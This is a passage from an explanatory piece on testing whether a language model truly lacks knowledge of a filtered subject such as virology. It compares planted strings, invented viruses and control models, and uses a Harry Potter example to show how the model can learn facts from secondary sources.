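A tester can therefore sometimes show that a model has knowledge without using any control models. If a model that is supposed to lack knowledge of virology recites a page from a virology paper, the tester doesn't need a threshold. But a model that can't recite the page may still have learned its content.

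### Why planted strings don't work for a broad skill

Suppose a tester ranks the model's accuracy in virology against its accuracy in 19 other subjects that the filter also removed. The 1 in 20 bound on the chance that virology comes first doesn't apply, because the developer filtered virology out for being dangerous and didn't pick it at random. Virology might come first in nearly every model that was never exposed to it, since its questions may be easier, the shortcuts more obvious or general biology more helpful.

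Developers also can't isolate a subject from the rest of the training data as they can a meaningless string. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose that J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random, and that Leo Osborne was equally likely. If a developer removes every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model will still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, news and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would need a model trained on the pages of a world in which all that other coverage was about Leo Osborne.

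This would be a false positive in a copyright case, since the model never saw the books. In an absence test, the model would correctly fail because it does know about Harry Potter, and the test is for knowledge from any source. Planted strings can show an outside tester whether a developer trained on certain virology papers, but not whether the model learned the same facts from lectures or news reports.

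A tester could also use invented facts, for example by writing descriptions of 100 fictitious viruses, adding one at random to the training data and keeping the other 99 unused. The bound applies again if the model can't learn about the chosen virus anywhere else. This would be a better rehearsal for an absence test than using meaningless strings, because the questions could require understanding as well as recall. It would show whether the test can detect a small amount of new biology in this model, but not how a never-exposed model would score on real virology.

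Testers could also use questions about invented viruses to estimate how often the tested model picks the right answer through format alone. If the tester chooses each correct answer at random from equally plausible options, no knowledge can help. On real questions, general knowledge of biology also helps, so a never-exposed model will probably score higher than it would on invented ones. Control models are used to measure how much higher, and how much that difference varies between runs.
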